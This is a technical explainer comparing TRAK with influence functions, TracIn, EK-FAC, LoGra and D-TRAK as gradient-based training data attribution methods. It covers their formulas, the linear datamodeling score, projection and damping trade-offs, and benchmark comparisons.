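# TRAK compared with influence functions and other gradient-based data attribution methods

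## How TRAK and the other gradient methods score a training example

TRAK is a data attribution method: it scores each training example by its effect on a chosen output of the trained model. The output might be a classifier's confidence that a photograph shows a cat, or the probability a language model gives to a sentence. A positive score means the example raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered it. Researchers use these scores to explain odd predictions and to find mislabeled or poisoned data. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, whose name is short for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel". The most similar methods are influence functions, which *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought to deep learning, TracIn (2020), and EK-FAC influence functions (2023). All of these methods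 use gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, giving the rate at which a loss or an output changes as that parameter changes.

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to delete it, train again and compare the two models' outputs. That takes one training run per example, or 50,000 runs for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photographs. The results would still be noisy, because changing only the random seed can produce quite a different model.

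Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, made better use of retraining. They trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear regression for each test image that predicts a network's output from which training images were present. The regression weights are the attribution scores. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one A100 graphics processor, or about 59 days of processor time in total. This much retraining is impractical for large language models, because a single pretraining run costs millions of dollars, according to Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

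### The influence function

Gradient methods start from the finished model and estimate where slightly different training data would have taken it. The influence function, an old tool of robust statistics, does this to first order. Suppose that one training example zᵢ counts for slightly more in the training loss. The rate at which an output f then changes is

influence of zᵢ on f(z) = −∇f(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

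Here z is the query, the example whose output needs explaining, and f(z) is that output, for instance the loss on z or the log-probability of an answer. ∇f(z) is the query gradient, and the superscript T transposes it from a column to a row so that the whole expression multiplies out to a single number. L(zᵢ) is the training loss on zᵢ, and ∇L(zᵢ) is the training gradient. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, with one row and one column per parameter. All of these quantities are evaluated at the model's final parameters.

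The formula reads most easily from the right. Extra weight on zᵢ pulls the parameters in the direction −∇L(zᵢ). The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a displacement, large in directions where the total training loss is flat and small where it rises steeply. The query gradient converts the displacement into a change in the output. Deleting zᵢ from a set of n examples amounts to giving it a weight of −1/n, so the predicted effect of deletion is the influence times −1/n. (Park and colleagues print the formula without its leading minus sign, which flips every score and changes nothing else.)

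Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. To show the effect of leaving it out, they trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of any two images is never negative either. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 therefore looked helpful for recognizing a test 7, but many turned out to be harmful when it was included.

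The derivation assumes that training reached the unique minimum of a strictly convex loss. Neural networks violate this assumption because many parameter settings fit the data equally well and engineers usually stop training early. As a result, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues or no inverse. The methods below differ mainly in what they use in place of the Hessian. The term *curvature matrix* refers to the Hessian or any of its substitutes.

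### Koh and Liang's iterative solution

For a model with p parameters, forming and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. At a million parameters, the second term alone is 10¹⁸. Koh and Liang avoid forming H explicitly. Multiplying one example's Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, so they use these products to solve for the vector s = H⁻¹∇f(z). The same s works for every training example, because each example's score is the negative inner product of s with its gradient.

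They tried two solvers. The conjugate gradient method passes through all the training data at every iteration. The other, which later papers call LiSSA, starts from the query gradient v and repeatedly replaces the current estimate u with v + (I − Hⱼ)u, where I is the identity matrix and Hⱼ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly drawn training example. If the losses are suitably scaled, the estimates settle around H⁻¹v. On a 7,840-parameter digit classifier, ten repeats of 5,000 iterations gave accurate influence estimates.

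For networks where H has negative eigenvalues, Koh and Liang add a damping term, a small constant λ, to its diagonal. They tested this on a convolutional network that had not converged, retraining it without each of the 100 most influential examples, one at a time. Predicted and actual changes in loss had an encouraging correlation of 0.86, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. The method also has to compute a new solution for every query, which often takes thousands of iterations and becomes the bottleneck as models grow.

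### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which doesn't use a curvature matrix. TracIn starts from how much the loss on the query fell at the training steps that used a given example. If training handles one example at a time, these reductions, summed over all the training examples, exactly equal the total fall in the query's loss between the first step and the last. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey by Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd, explains that the earlier methods define influence through changes to the training set, whereas TracIn keeps the set fixed and follows the parameters through time.

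The computation is simple. A step on zᵢ with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇L(zᵢ), so the query's loss falls by roughly η times the inner product of the two gradients. Since nobody stores the parameters after every step, the practical version adds up these products over a few saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, zᵢ) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z; θₜ) · ∇L(zᵢ; θₜ)

where θₜ is the parameter vector at checkpoint t and ηₜ the learning rate around that time. In the terms of the influence function, TracIn puts the identity matrix in place of H and sums over several points of the training run. A positive score means that the example lowered the query's loss.

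This sum approximates the exact accounting in two ways. It estimates each step's effect to first order, and it uses only selected checkpoints. The first-order estimate was accurate on a small digit classifier, where it correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss. The use of selected checkpoints is the weaker approximation. Pruthi and colleagues found that different checkpoints highlight different examples. When they searched for mislabeled CIFAR-10 images, the 30th checkpoint turned up more deer and frogs, and the 150th more trucks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also says that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

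Pruthi and colleagues also argue against using leave-one-out to define an example's influence. If the training set holds two copies of an image, deleting one changes almost nothing, so both copies score near zero even though together they matter. TracIn gives credit to both. However, its scores do not predict what retraining on different data would do, which is what most later evaluations measure.

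### EK-FAC

To get a form of the curvature matrix that is practical to compute for a language model, Grosse and colleagues replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Hessian that results from treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. It has no negative eigenvalues, so adding the damping term λI ensures that the inverse exists. With this substitution, the score estimates the result of a more local experiment instead of full retraining. The experiment starts from the final parameters and increases the weight on zᵢ while penalizing any drift in the parameters and in the model's other outputs.

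G is still far too large to store, so an approximation called K-FAC replaces it with smaller matrices. K-FAC treats the layers as independent, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the layer's inputs and the error signal arriving at its outputs, and K-FAC assumes that the two are statistically independent. The block then factors into a small matrix A for the inputs and a small matrix S for the error signals, so inverting the block only requires inverting A and S. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, ignoring biases, so its full block would have 10¹² entries, while A and S have a million each.

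EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) partly corrects the error introduced by the independence assumption. It keeps the eigenvectors of the factored block but replaces the eigenvalues with direct measurements of how much the gradients vary along each eigenvector. This matters for transformers, where a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a sequence. Grosse and colleagues fit A and S as if the tokens were independent, then compute the eigenvalues from the exact summed gradients. Damping adds λ to each eigenvalue. To multiply a vector by the inverse, the method rotates the vector into the eigenvector basis, divides each coordinate by its damped eigenvalue, and rotates the result back.

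They ran the method on four language models of 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They considered only the parameters in the multilayer-perceptron layers and treated attention and embeddings as fixed. *Usable XAI* (2024), a survey with case studies, later applied EK-FAC to open models ranging in size from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) to LLaMA 2 (13 billion).

To check accuracy, Grosse and colleagues ran the local experiment directly on several small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC matched the results about as well as LiSSA did and was orders of magnitude faster over several queries. Both beat the plain inner product of gradients, which is TracIn with a single checkpoint. But the local experiment has the Gauss-Newton matrix built into it, so the comparison was likely to favor methods that model that matrix.

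Once the inversion takes little compute, computing the training gradients takes the most. A pass over the full pretraining corpus requires about as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues therefore either preselect 10,000 sequences by word overlap with the query, or compress the query vectors and process many queries in one pass over a larger sample.

### TRAK's five steps

TRAK reduces the dimension of every query and training gradient until the curvature matrix is small enough to invert directly. Its derivation treats the network as a logistic regression, and statisticians have had a good formula since 1981 for estimating how removing a training example changes such a model.

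The first step chooses an output and linearizes it. For a classifier that gives probability p to the correct class, Park and colleagues take the log-odds, f = log(p / (1 − p)). Written in terms of f, the usual cross-entropy loss −log p becomes log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the loss of a logistic regression. (At p = 0.9, f is about 2.2 and both expressions give 0.105.) This holds for any number of classes, so a thousand-class problem needs one regression instead of a million pairwise ones. They then replace f with its first-order Taylor expansion around the final parameters θ*:

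f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ\*) + ∇f(z; θ\*)ᵀ(θ − θ\*)

This approximation is linear in θ, with the gradient ∇f(z; θ\*) as the input features. The loss curves sharply as f changes, so a linear approximation to the loss would be poor. Linearizing only f leaves that curvature to the logistic regression, which handles it properly.

This regression has as many input features as the network has parameters. The second step reduces that number by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix P with k columns, which gives a vector φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z) of length k. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this projection roughly preserves inner products. That is enough because gradient descent in the linearized model depends on the gradients only through their inner products. Park and colleagues used values of k from 1,000 to 20,000, depending on the dataset. For 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, P would fill more than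 a terabyte, so their software generates its entries as needed without storing them.

Now the deletion formula applies. Remove example i from a logistic regression, take a single Newton step from the old optimum, and the output for a query with features x changes by approximately

xᵀ(XᵀRX)⁻¹xᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / [1 − xᵢᵀ(XᵀRX)⁻¹xᵢ · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

The rows of X are the training inputs, pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class of example i, and R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The denominator allows for the fact that example i contributed to the curvature itself. Park and colleagues found that the denominator and R made little difference in practice and dropped both. What remains is the core of TRAK, equation 13 of their paper:

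τ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

Φ has n rows, one k-dimensional projected gradient per training example, so ΦᵀΦ is only k by k. Q is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 − pᵢ. The result is a row of n scores, and the score of example i is φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ multiplied by 1 − pᵢ.

Q weights each training example by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so examples the model predicts poorly count more. An image with p = 0.99 gets a factor of 0.01, and one with p = 0.6 gets 0.4, forty times as much. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss equals 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds. Q therefore converts TRAK's log-odds gradients into the loss gradients that the influence function uses. However, Yu and colleagues get better results on language models when they leave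 Q out.

The same identity connects TRAK's score to the influence function. When −(1 − pᵢ)∇f(zᵢ) replaces ∇L(zᵢ) in the influence function, the two minus signs cancel. For this loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix after projection is proportional to ΦᵀRΦ. Using it as the curvature matrix and dropping R gives equation 13, up to a constant factor. Park and colleagues remark that computing Koh and Liang's influence function with the Gauss-Newton approximation is another way to motivate their single-model score. TRAK and EK-FAC thus start from the same matrix but simplify the computation differently. EK-FAC uses full-length gradients and approximates the matrix layer by layer, while TRAK shortens the gradients so that the matrix is smaller and retains the terms that connect different layers. LoGra, a later method, combines shortened gradients with layer-by-layer curvature.

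The fourth step has no counterpart in the classical formula. Park and colleagues train M models, each on a random half of the training data, and average over them. For numerical stability, they average the Q matrices and the remaining factors separately, then multiply the two averages. Averaging smooths out differences between models that come from the random seed rather than from any training example. Using random halves also addresses the objection about duplicates, because about half of them contain exactly one of an image's two copies, and removing that copy would then affect the model. Strictly, a model trained on one half can only be used to score the examples in that half, but Park and colleagues update the scores of all n examples from every model because this gave marginally better results.

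The last step, which is optional, is soft-thresholding. It moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. With a threshold of 1, the scores 4, 1, 0 and −2 become 3, 0, 0 and −1. The idea is that a prediction depends on only a few training examples, so most small scores are noise. Soft-thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes), but not on two tasks with two classes.

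### The linear datamodeling score

Much of the later literature compares these methods using the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues proposed. The LDS tests whether attribution scores predict the results of real retraining. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data and, for each subset, add up the scores of its examples to predict the model's output on a query. They then train a model on that subset and record its actual output. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many queries. It is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and around 0 if the scores carry no information.

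Take four training examples with scores 4, 1, 0 and −2, and four subsets of two examples each:

| Subset | Predicted output | Rank | Output after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |
| {1, 4} | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 | 1.1 | 3 |
| {2, 3} | 1 + 0 = 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |

The scores rank the first two subsets in the wrong order and the other two correctly. The rank differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares sum to 2. Spearman's formula for m items without ties is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (m(m² − 1)), which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The predictions are about twice the real outputs, but this doesn't affect the correlation, which depends only on order. A method can therefore ignore constant factors, as TRAK does.

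Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five models on each and averaged the five outputs to reduce noise from the random seed. They then averaged the correlation over 2,000 queries. The LDS assumes that the effects of training examples add up, so no method can score well on an output that depends on combinations of examples in a strongly non-additive way. It also suits TRAK rather closely, because TRAK averages over models trained on random halves, and on CIFAR-10 Park and colleagues chose the soft threshold by the LDS it produced on those models, without using extra ones. TracIn was designed to divide up the loss reduction within a single run, so a low LDS for TracIn partly reflects that different goal.

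## What linearization and random projection lose

TRAK approximates the effect of retraining by linearizing the model's output, randomly projecting its gradients, and taking a single Newton step. To see which parts of the formula matter, Park and colleagues removed or restored them one at a time and measured the LDS on CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10. They used a projection dimension of 2,000 and left out soft-thresholding.

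| Version of the formula | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK's formula | 0.499 |
| Denominator restored | 0.499 |
| Denominator and R restored | 0.430 |
| R restored | 0.403 |
| Q multiplied in before averaging over models | 0.416 |
| Q removed | 0.391 |
| Curvature matrix removed | 0.056 |

Without the curvature matrix, the score is an inner product of gradients weighted by Q, much like TracIn's, and it predicts almost nothing. Most of TRAK's accuracy therefore depends on the inverse (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹. Including Q raises the LDS by about 0.11 here, although Yu and colleagues get better results without it on language models. Park and colleagues dropped R from the derived formula as unimportant, but restoring it unexpectedly lowers the LDS by 0.07 to 0.10.

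The linearization also has to cover the whole network. In tests by Park and colleagues that averaged over 100 models, using only the last layer's gradients lowered the LDS from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2, from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI, a question-answering task for the language model BERT.

### The size of each error

These experiments compare versions of TRAK with one another, but they don't show how far any version is from the truth. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) derive the error that each approximation introduces relative to the exact leave-one-out influence, which is the change in the model's output on a query after retraining without one example. They work out two extreme cases. The query is the training example itself in the related case and is statistically independent of the training set in the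 unrelated case.

The results depend on n, the number of training examples, d, the number of parameters, and ‖β\*‖, the length of the true parameter vector that generated the data. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the sizes are:

| Quantity | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | ‖β\*‖² / n | ‖β\*‖ / n |
| Error from linearization | ‖β\*‖² / n | ‖β\*‖ / n |
| Error from the Newton step | ‖β\*‖² / n¹·⁵ | ‖β\*‖ / n¹·⁵ |
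| Score after projection | (k/d) ‖β\*‖² / n | √(k/d) ‖β\*‖ / n |

The linearization error is as large as the influence, and adding training data does not reduce the ratio between them. Linearization discards the second derivatives of the model's output, which can contribute as much to the Hessian as the part that remains. The Gauss-Newton matrix in EK-FAC also omits these derivatives.

The Newton step adds very little error. The error is smaller than the influence by a factor of √n, or about 100 for 10,000 examples. In simulations, it shrank even faster than this bound as n grew.

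Errors this large can easily swap the ranks of two examples with similar influence, so TRAK does not preserve exact rankings. But a related example's true influence is larger than an unrelated one's by a factor of about ‖β\*‖, which is 10 in the simulations, and linearization preserves that gap. Real queries usually lie between these two extremes. If the query's inputs have correlation α with those of a training example, both the influence and the errors scale with α, as long as α is large enough for the example's score to stand out from the unrelated scores.

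Random projection can erase the gap between the scores of related and unrelated examples. This is easiest to see when the curvature is equal in all directions. Projecting to k dimensions and inverting then amounts to keeping a random k-dimensional slice of the d-dimensional space. A related example's score depends on the squared length of its gradient, and the slice keeps a fraction k/d of that squared length. An unrelated example's score is a sum of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. Such sums grow with the square root of the number of terms, so the score shrinks only to √(k/d) of its original size. The ratio between the two scores is therefore multiplied by √(k/d). At k/d = 1/100, a related example's score of 10 and an unrelated example's score of 1 both fall to 0.1.

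Tong and colleagues checked this in two experiments. The first used a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. They took the absolute values of the scores and divided the 5th percentile for related pairs by the 95th percentile for unrelated pairs. A ratio above 1 means that nearly all related pairs have larger scores than nearly all unrelated pairs. The second experiment used a linear classifier with 1,800 parameters on CIFAR-10 images. For each of 100 test images, they ranked 100 training images by approximate score and by exact influence.

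| Scores | Separation ratio, simulation | Top image correct, CIFAR-10 | Overlap of top ten, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact influence | 1.66 | – | – |
| Linearized | 1.49 | 74 of 100 | 0.77 |
| With Newton step | 1.49 | 75 of 100 | 0.77 |
| Projected, k = 0.75d | 1.42 | 68 of 100 | 0.58 |
| Projected, k = 0.5d | 1.11 | 44 of 100 | 0.47 |
| Projected, k = 0.25d | 0.89 | 26 of 100 | 0.34 |
| Projected, k = 0.1d | 0.42 | – | – |

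Linearized scores in the simulation were mostly 1.6 to 1.8 times too large, but they still separated the two groups. With projection to a quarter of d, the groups already overlapped. On CIFAR-10, linearization found the right top image for about three-quarters of the test images, but it put the top five in the right order for only 6 of the 100. Projection to a quarter of d lost much more, although its top-ten overlap of 0.34 is above the 0.10 expected by chance.

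The theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, a unique minimum, and curvature of similar strength in every direction. The first assumption is a serious limit because TRAK is usually applied to neural networks with far more parameters than examples. For such models, Tong and colleagues outline a version of the analysis with a ridge penalty, which penalizes large parameters. They expect the same shrinkage if the other assumptions hold, but they do not give a complete proof.

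Those other assumptions matter a great deal at scale. For a network with 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, k/d is about 1/293,000. Taken literally, the theory would then require a related example to start with a lead of more than 540 to 1. Real networks probably need a smaller lead, because their curvature is concentrated in relatively few directions.

### Projection dimension and damping

Park and colleagues found that on CIFAR-2, the LDS rose and then fell as they increased k. The peak moved to higher values of k as they averaged over more models, from 10 up to 100. In Tong and colleagues' theory, by contrast, a larger k always helps.

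*TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* suggests that projection to few dimensions acts as regularization, keeping the estimate from fitting noise. When the projection dimension k is large relative to the number of training examples, some eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ are close to zero. Inverting the matrix turns these into very large numbers, which amplify gradient noise in those directions. A smaller k avoids the problem but approximates the original gradients less well. A similar effect is known from linear regression on compressed features. The hypothesis also fits the finding that the best k rises as TRAK averages over more models, since averaging reduces the noise that limits k.

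Averaging also helps in Tong and colleagues' theory, but for a different reason. Each model has its own random projection, so scores for unrelated examples partly cancel in the average and shrink by a further factor of √M, where M is the number of models, while scores for related examples do not cancel. As a result, M × k has to be large enough, instead of k alone. This result applies to averaging the complete scores. TRAK averages Q separately, which leaves a bias in the scores that more models do not remove, although the gap between related and unrelated examples keeps its order of magnitude. In Park and colleagues' ablation, separate averaging nevertheless gave the higher LDS, 0.499 against 0.416.

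If small projections help by regularizing, then damping, which adds λ to every eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, should also help, without discarding dimensions. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied λ and k together. With k = 8,192 and little damping, TRAK did poorly. Once they tuned λ, larger projections gave a better LDS. They conclude that Park and colleagues saw a decline because the damping was not tuned enough. This supports the regularization hypothesis and suggests that tuning λ can keep LDS from peaking and then falling as k grows.

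Damping also matters for other methods. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of Koh and Liang's influence function, computed with conjugate gradients. Both TRAK and LoGra became more sensitive to λ as k grew. The best settings also differed between datasets and models, so the results of a comparison that uses default settings may depend as much on the settings as on the methods.

Tuning λ on the LDS requires retraining many models, which gradient methods are meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the rank correlation in the LDS with an ordinary correlation over all subsets of a given size, and analyze mathematically how it changes with λ. They then derive an indicator from this analysis for choosing λ without retraining. The indicator worked well on several datasets and variants of influence functions.

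*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why k and λ interact. Park and colleagues justify projection by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which a k proportional to log n is enough to roughly preserve the distances between n gradients. But an influence score depends on the inverse of the curvature matrix. Projection changes the matrix before it is inverted, and preserving the distances between gradients does not guarantee that the inverse is preserved.

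Without damping, projection leaves all scores between gradients in the matrix's range unchanged if it keeps every direction in that range distinct. This requires k to be at least the matrix's rank, the number of directions in which it is nonzero. If k is smaller, no guarantee on the relative error can hold for all pairs. In networks with more parameters than examples, the rank is typically about n. For CIFAR-10, k would therefore need to be about 50,000, well above the 1,000 to 20,000 that Park and colleagues used.

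With damping, the requirement depends on the *effective dimension*:

d_λ = Σⱼ λⱼ / (λⱼ + λ)

where λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix. An eigenvalue much larger than λ counts as almost 1, and one much smaller counts as almost 0. Suppose the eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and λ is 1. The rank is 5, but the effective dimension is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 2.5. For an error tolerance of ε, k has to be on the order of d_λ/ε². When the eigenvalues fall off quickly, as Hu and colleagues observe in practice, this can be far less than the rank.

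This theory is compatible with Tong and colleagues' results. If the curvature is about equally strong in all d directions, the rank is d, and projecting to fewer than d dimensions distorts the scores. With enough damping, the more concentrated the curvature is, the less projection distorts the scores.

Projection adds another error for queries outside the training set. Part of a new query's gradient may point in directions where the curvature matrix is zero. When the matrix is built from training gradients, this part contributes nothing to the exact score. Random projection mixes it with the other directions, so it introduces an error in the projected score that shrinks as 1/√k. All these guarantees concern how well projection reproduces the full-length influence function, not how well that function predicts retraining. More damping can make the function easier to approximate without making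 its predictions more accurate.

### LoGra

A larger k helps only if the projection is computationally feasible. TRAK's software doesn't store its dense d × k random matrix, but it still has to multiply by it and hold each example's full gradient in memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient takes 32 GB. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) introduced LoGra (low-rank gradient projection) to avoid both this multiplication and storing the full gradient.

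LoGra, like K-FAC, relies on the fact that a linear layer's weight gradient for one token is the outer product of the input activations and the loss gradient at the output. LoGra projects these two vectors separately, takes the outer product of the shorter vectors, and sums over the tokens in the sequence. This gives the same result as forming the full weight gradient and multiplying it by the Kronecker product of the two small projection matrices.

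For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, projecting each side to 64 dimensions gives a projected gradient with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. The two projection matrices have 64,000 entries each, whereas a dense matrix from a million weights to 4,096 dimensions would have 4.1 billion. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a projected dimension k of about 4,000, Choe and colleagues estimate that LoGra's matrices need about 1 GB of storage and a dense one 128 TB. LoGra's computation per example grows with √(dk) instead of dk, where d is the number of weights.

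LoGra adds a small side branch to each layer, with one projection at each end and a bottleneck in the middle. The bottleneck's weights are zero, so the branch does not change the model's output, and the gradient with respect to those weights is exactly the projected gradient. The accompanying software, LogIX, collects activations and gradients through PyTorch hooks, so users can keep their existing training code.

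LoGra's two projections can be random or, as in principal component analysis (PCA), keep the directions in which activations and output gradients vary most. Choe and colleagues motivate the PCA version by showing that damping multiplies the contribution of each eigenvector by λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ), the same ratio that appears in the effective dimension. Damping therefore shrinks the contributions of the weak directions, which a PCA projection removes entirely. Hu and colleagues' guarantees extend to LoGra's paired projections if the curvature matrix factors as in K-FAC and each projection is large enough for its own factor of that matrix.

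Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC, TRAK, gradient inner products and similarity of internal representations. They used a small network on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on WikiText. Besides measuring the LDS, they deleted the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and measured how much the output changed. LoGra performed slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than the other methods. PCA projections beat random ones on the two image tasks but not on GPT-2, perhaps because the K-FAC approximation used to compute them did not suit transformers.

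The comparison with TRAK shows that LoGra makes better use of a single checkpoint, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the factored projection. Every method had only one final checkpoint, which is realistic for large language models but prevents TRAK from averaging over models. LoGra also projected each layer to 128 × 128 = 16,384 dimensions and used damping, which TRAK's standard formula lacks. The GPT-2 test did not include TRAK because no public implementation for language modeling existed.

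The savings in time and memory at scale are clearer. Choe and colleagues scored a billion tokens of web text for the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama3-8B-Instruct on A100 processors with 80 GB of memory. TRAK ran out of memory on models with billions of parameters. EK-FAC ran, but it had to recompute the training gradients for every batch of queries and scored 12.2 pairs of training and query sequences per second. LoGra computed the projected gradients once, saved them to disk and scored 79,004 pairs per second, about 6,500 times as many as EK-FAC, using a fifth of the memory.

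Much of that speedup comes from processing 256 queries at a time instead of 4. With 4 queries, LoGra was about 130 times as fast as EK-FAC. LoGra's saved gradients took 3.5 TB of disk space, compared with 89 GB for EK-FAC's stored data. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 processor hours for 256 queries. At the measured speeds, LoGra would need about 59 hours to compute and save the gradients, then less than two hours for scoring.

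Retraining tests weren't feasible at this size, so Choe and colleagues inspected the top-scoring texts by eye. They first normalized the scores, because texts with very large gradients otherwise dominated the results. For Llama3 and GPT2-XL, the top texts often shared a topic or style with the model's output. For example, when Llama3 answered a question about a device for manipulating dreams, the top match was an article about inducing lucid dreams. For the weaker Pythia-1.4B, the top texts were often irrelevant. One of its answers about American healthcare ended in a garbled web address, and two of the top three texts for that answer were mostly lists of image links.

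### The choice of output function

A better projection does not determine which function to linearize. TRAK uses the log-odds for classifiers, but other kinds of models have no such obvious choice.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, studied image generators that learn to remove noise. During training, the network receives a noisy image and predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. Under TRAK's derivation, attributing this loss requires its gradient. Zheng and colleagues got better results with the gradient of the squared length of the predicted noise, which leaves out the actual noise. They call this variant D-TRAK.

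With a single model and gradients averaged over 100 noise levels, the LDS on held-out images rose from 0.236 to 0.337 on CIFAR-2 and from 0.136 to 0.206 on CIFAR-10. For a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on paintings in two styles, it rose from 0.273 to 0.324. Zheng and colleagues also tried a range of mixtures of the two gradients on CIFAR-2, and the mixture that matched TRAK's derivation performed worst.

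D-TRAK also outperformed TRAK in a removal test. Zheng and colleagues deleted the 1,000 training images that each method scored highest, retrained the model and generated images again from the same random seeds. On CIFAR-2, the median similarity between the old and new images, measured with the vision-language model CLIP, was 0.943 for TRAK's selection and 0.881 for D-TRAK's, so removing D-TRAK's selection changed the generated images more. Zheng and colleagues have no satisfactory theoretical explanation for why the substitute works better.

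## How many trained models TRAK needs, and how it scores against its rivals

Much of TRAK's published accuracy comes from averaging over several trained models. Park and colleagues used four datasets to compare TRAK with TracIn, datamodels, and Koh and Liang's influence function. Each entry in the table gives the LDS, then the number of trained models and the minutes of computation on one A100 processor.

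| Dataset | TRAK | TracIn | Influence function | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5; 3) | 0.056 (100; 100) | – | 0.162 (1,000; 500) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20; 20) | 0.056 (20; 60) | 0.037 (1; 20,000) | 0.199 (5,000; 2,500) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10; 640) | 0.077 (1; 284) | 0.114 (1; 18,000) | 0.344 (20,000; 176,000) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100; 2,920) | 0.008 (1; 76) | 0.037 (20; over 100,000) | 0.145 (30,000; 525,000) |

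TRAK has the highest LDS on every dataset. Datamodels took 125 to 275 times as long as TRAK and scored lower, although they can overtake it with more retraining. The influence function's times cover a separate solution for every test query, so 20,000 minutes for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 is two minutes per query.

TRAK beat TracIn on CIFAR-10 with the same number of models, 20, and on CIFAR-2 with one-twentieth as many. Its lead on QNLI and ImageNet may partly reflect unequal model counts, since TracIn had a single model there and TRAK had 10 and 100. On CIFAR-2, TRAK with one model scored 0.096, still above the 0.056 that TracIn got with 100. That lead of 0.04 grows to about 0.15 when TRAK uses 5 models and 0.46 when it uses 100, so most of the lead at those counts comes from averaging over models.

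The comparison is less fair to influence functions. Park and colleagues computed them for the last layer only, because the LiSSA solver diverged or ran out of memory when they included more layers. On QNLI, last-layer TRAK scored 0.195, almost the same as the 0.19 they report for the influence function alongside that test. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) introduces ASTRA, which runs hundreds more iterations than EK-FAC to compute the inverse accurately. Influence functions computed this way reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings. The scores of 0.037 and 0.114 therefore partly reflect a poor solver and the missing layers.

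### Why averaging helps

A score from one model partly reflects that model's random seed. The LDS compares scores with outputs averaged over several retrained models, which cancels most of the seed's effect on the outputs. Averaging the scores across models removes much of the same noise from the prediction.

Training each model on a different random half of the data also brings TRAK closer to what datamodels estimate. This helps because datamodels directly optimize the kind of prediction that the LDS measures. A datamodel's weight for an example is close to the average output of models trained with the example minus the average output of models trained without it. This difference is roughly the leave-one-out effect averaged over many random training sets. With a single model, TRAK estimates this effect for just one training set. Training models on different random halves lets TRAK average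 its estimates over several training sets.

The order of averaging and scoring also matters. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues got an LDS of 0.499 when they computed scores for each model and then averaged them, compared with 0.120 when they first averaged the inner products between gradients across models and computed one set of scores from the result. The models' gradients seem to carry different information, which is lost when they are merged before scoring.

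Training a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and computing its gradients takes about a minute, so adding models is practical for a small image classifier. The 100 ImageNet models took two days of processor time, and repeating the pretraining of a large language model ten times to explain an output would be impractical. Averaging also produces a score that describes what the training procedure tends to produce, whereas the user of a deployed language model usually wants to explain that particular model.

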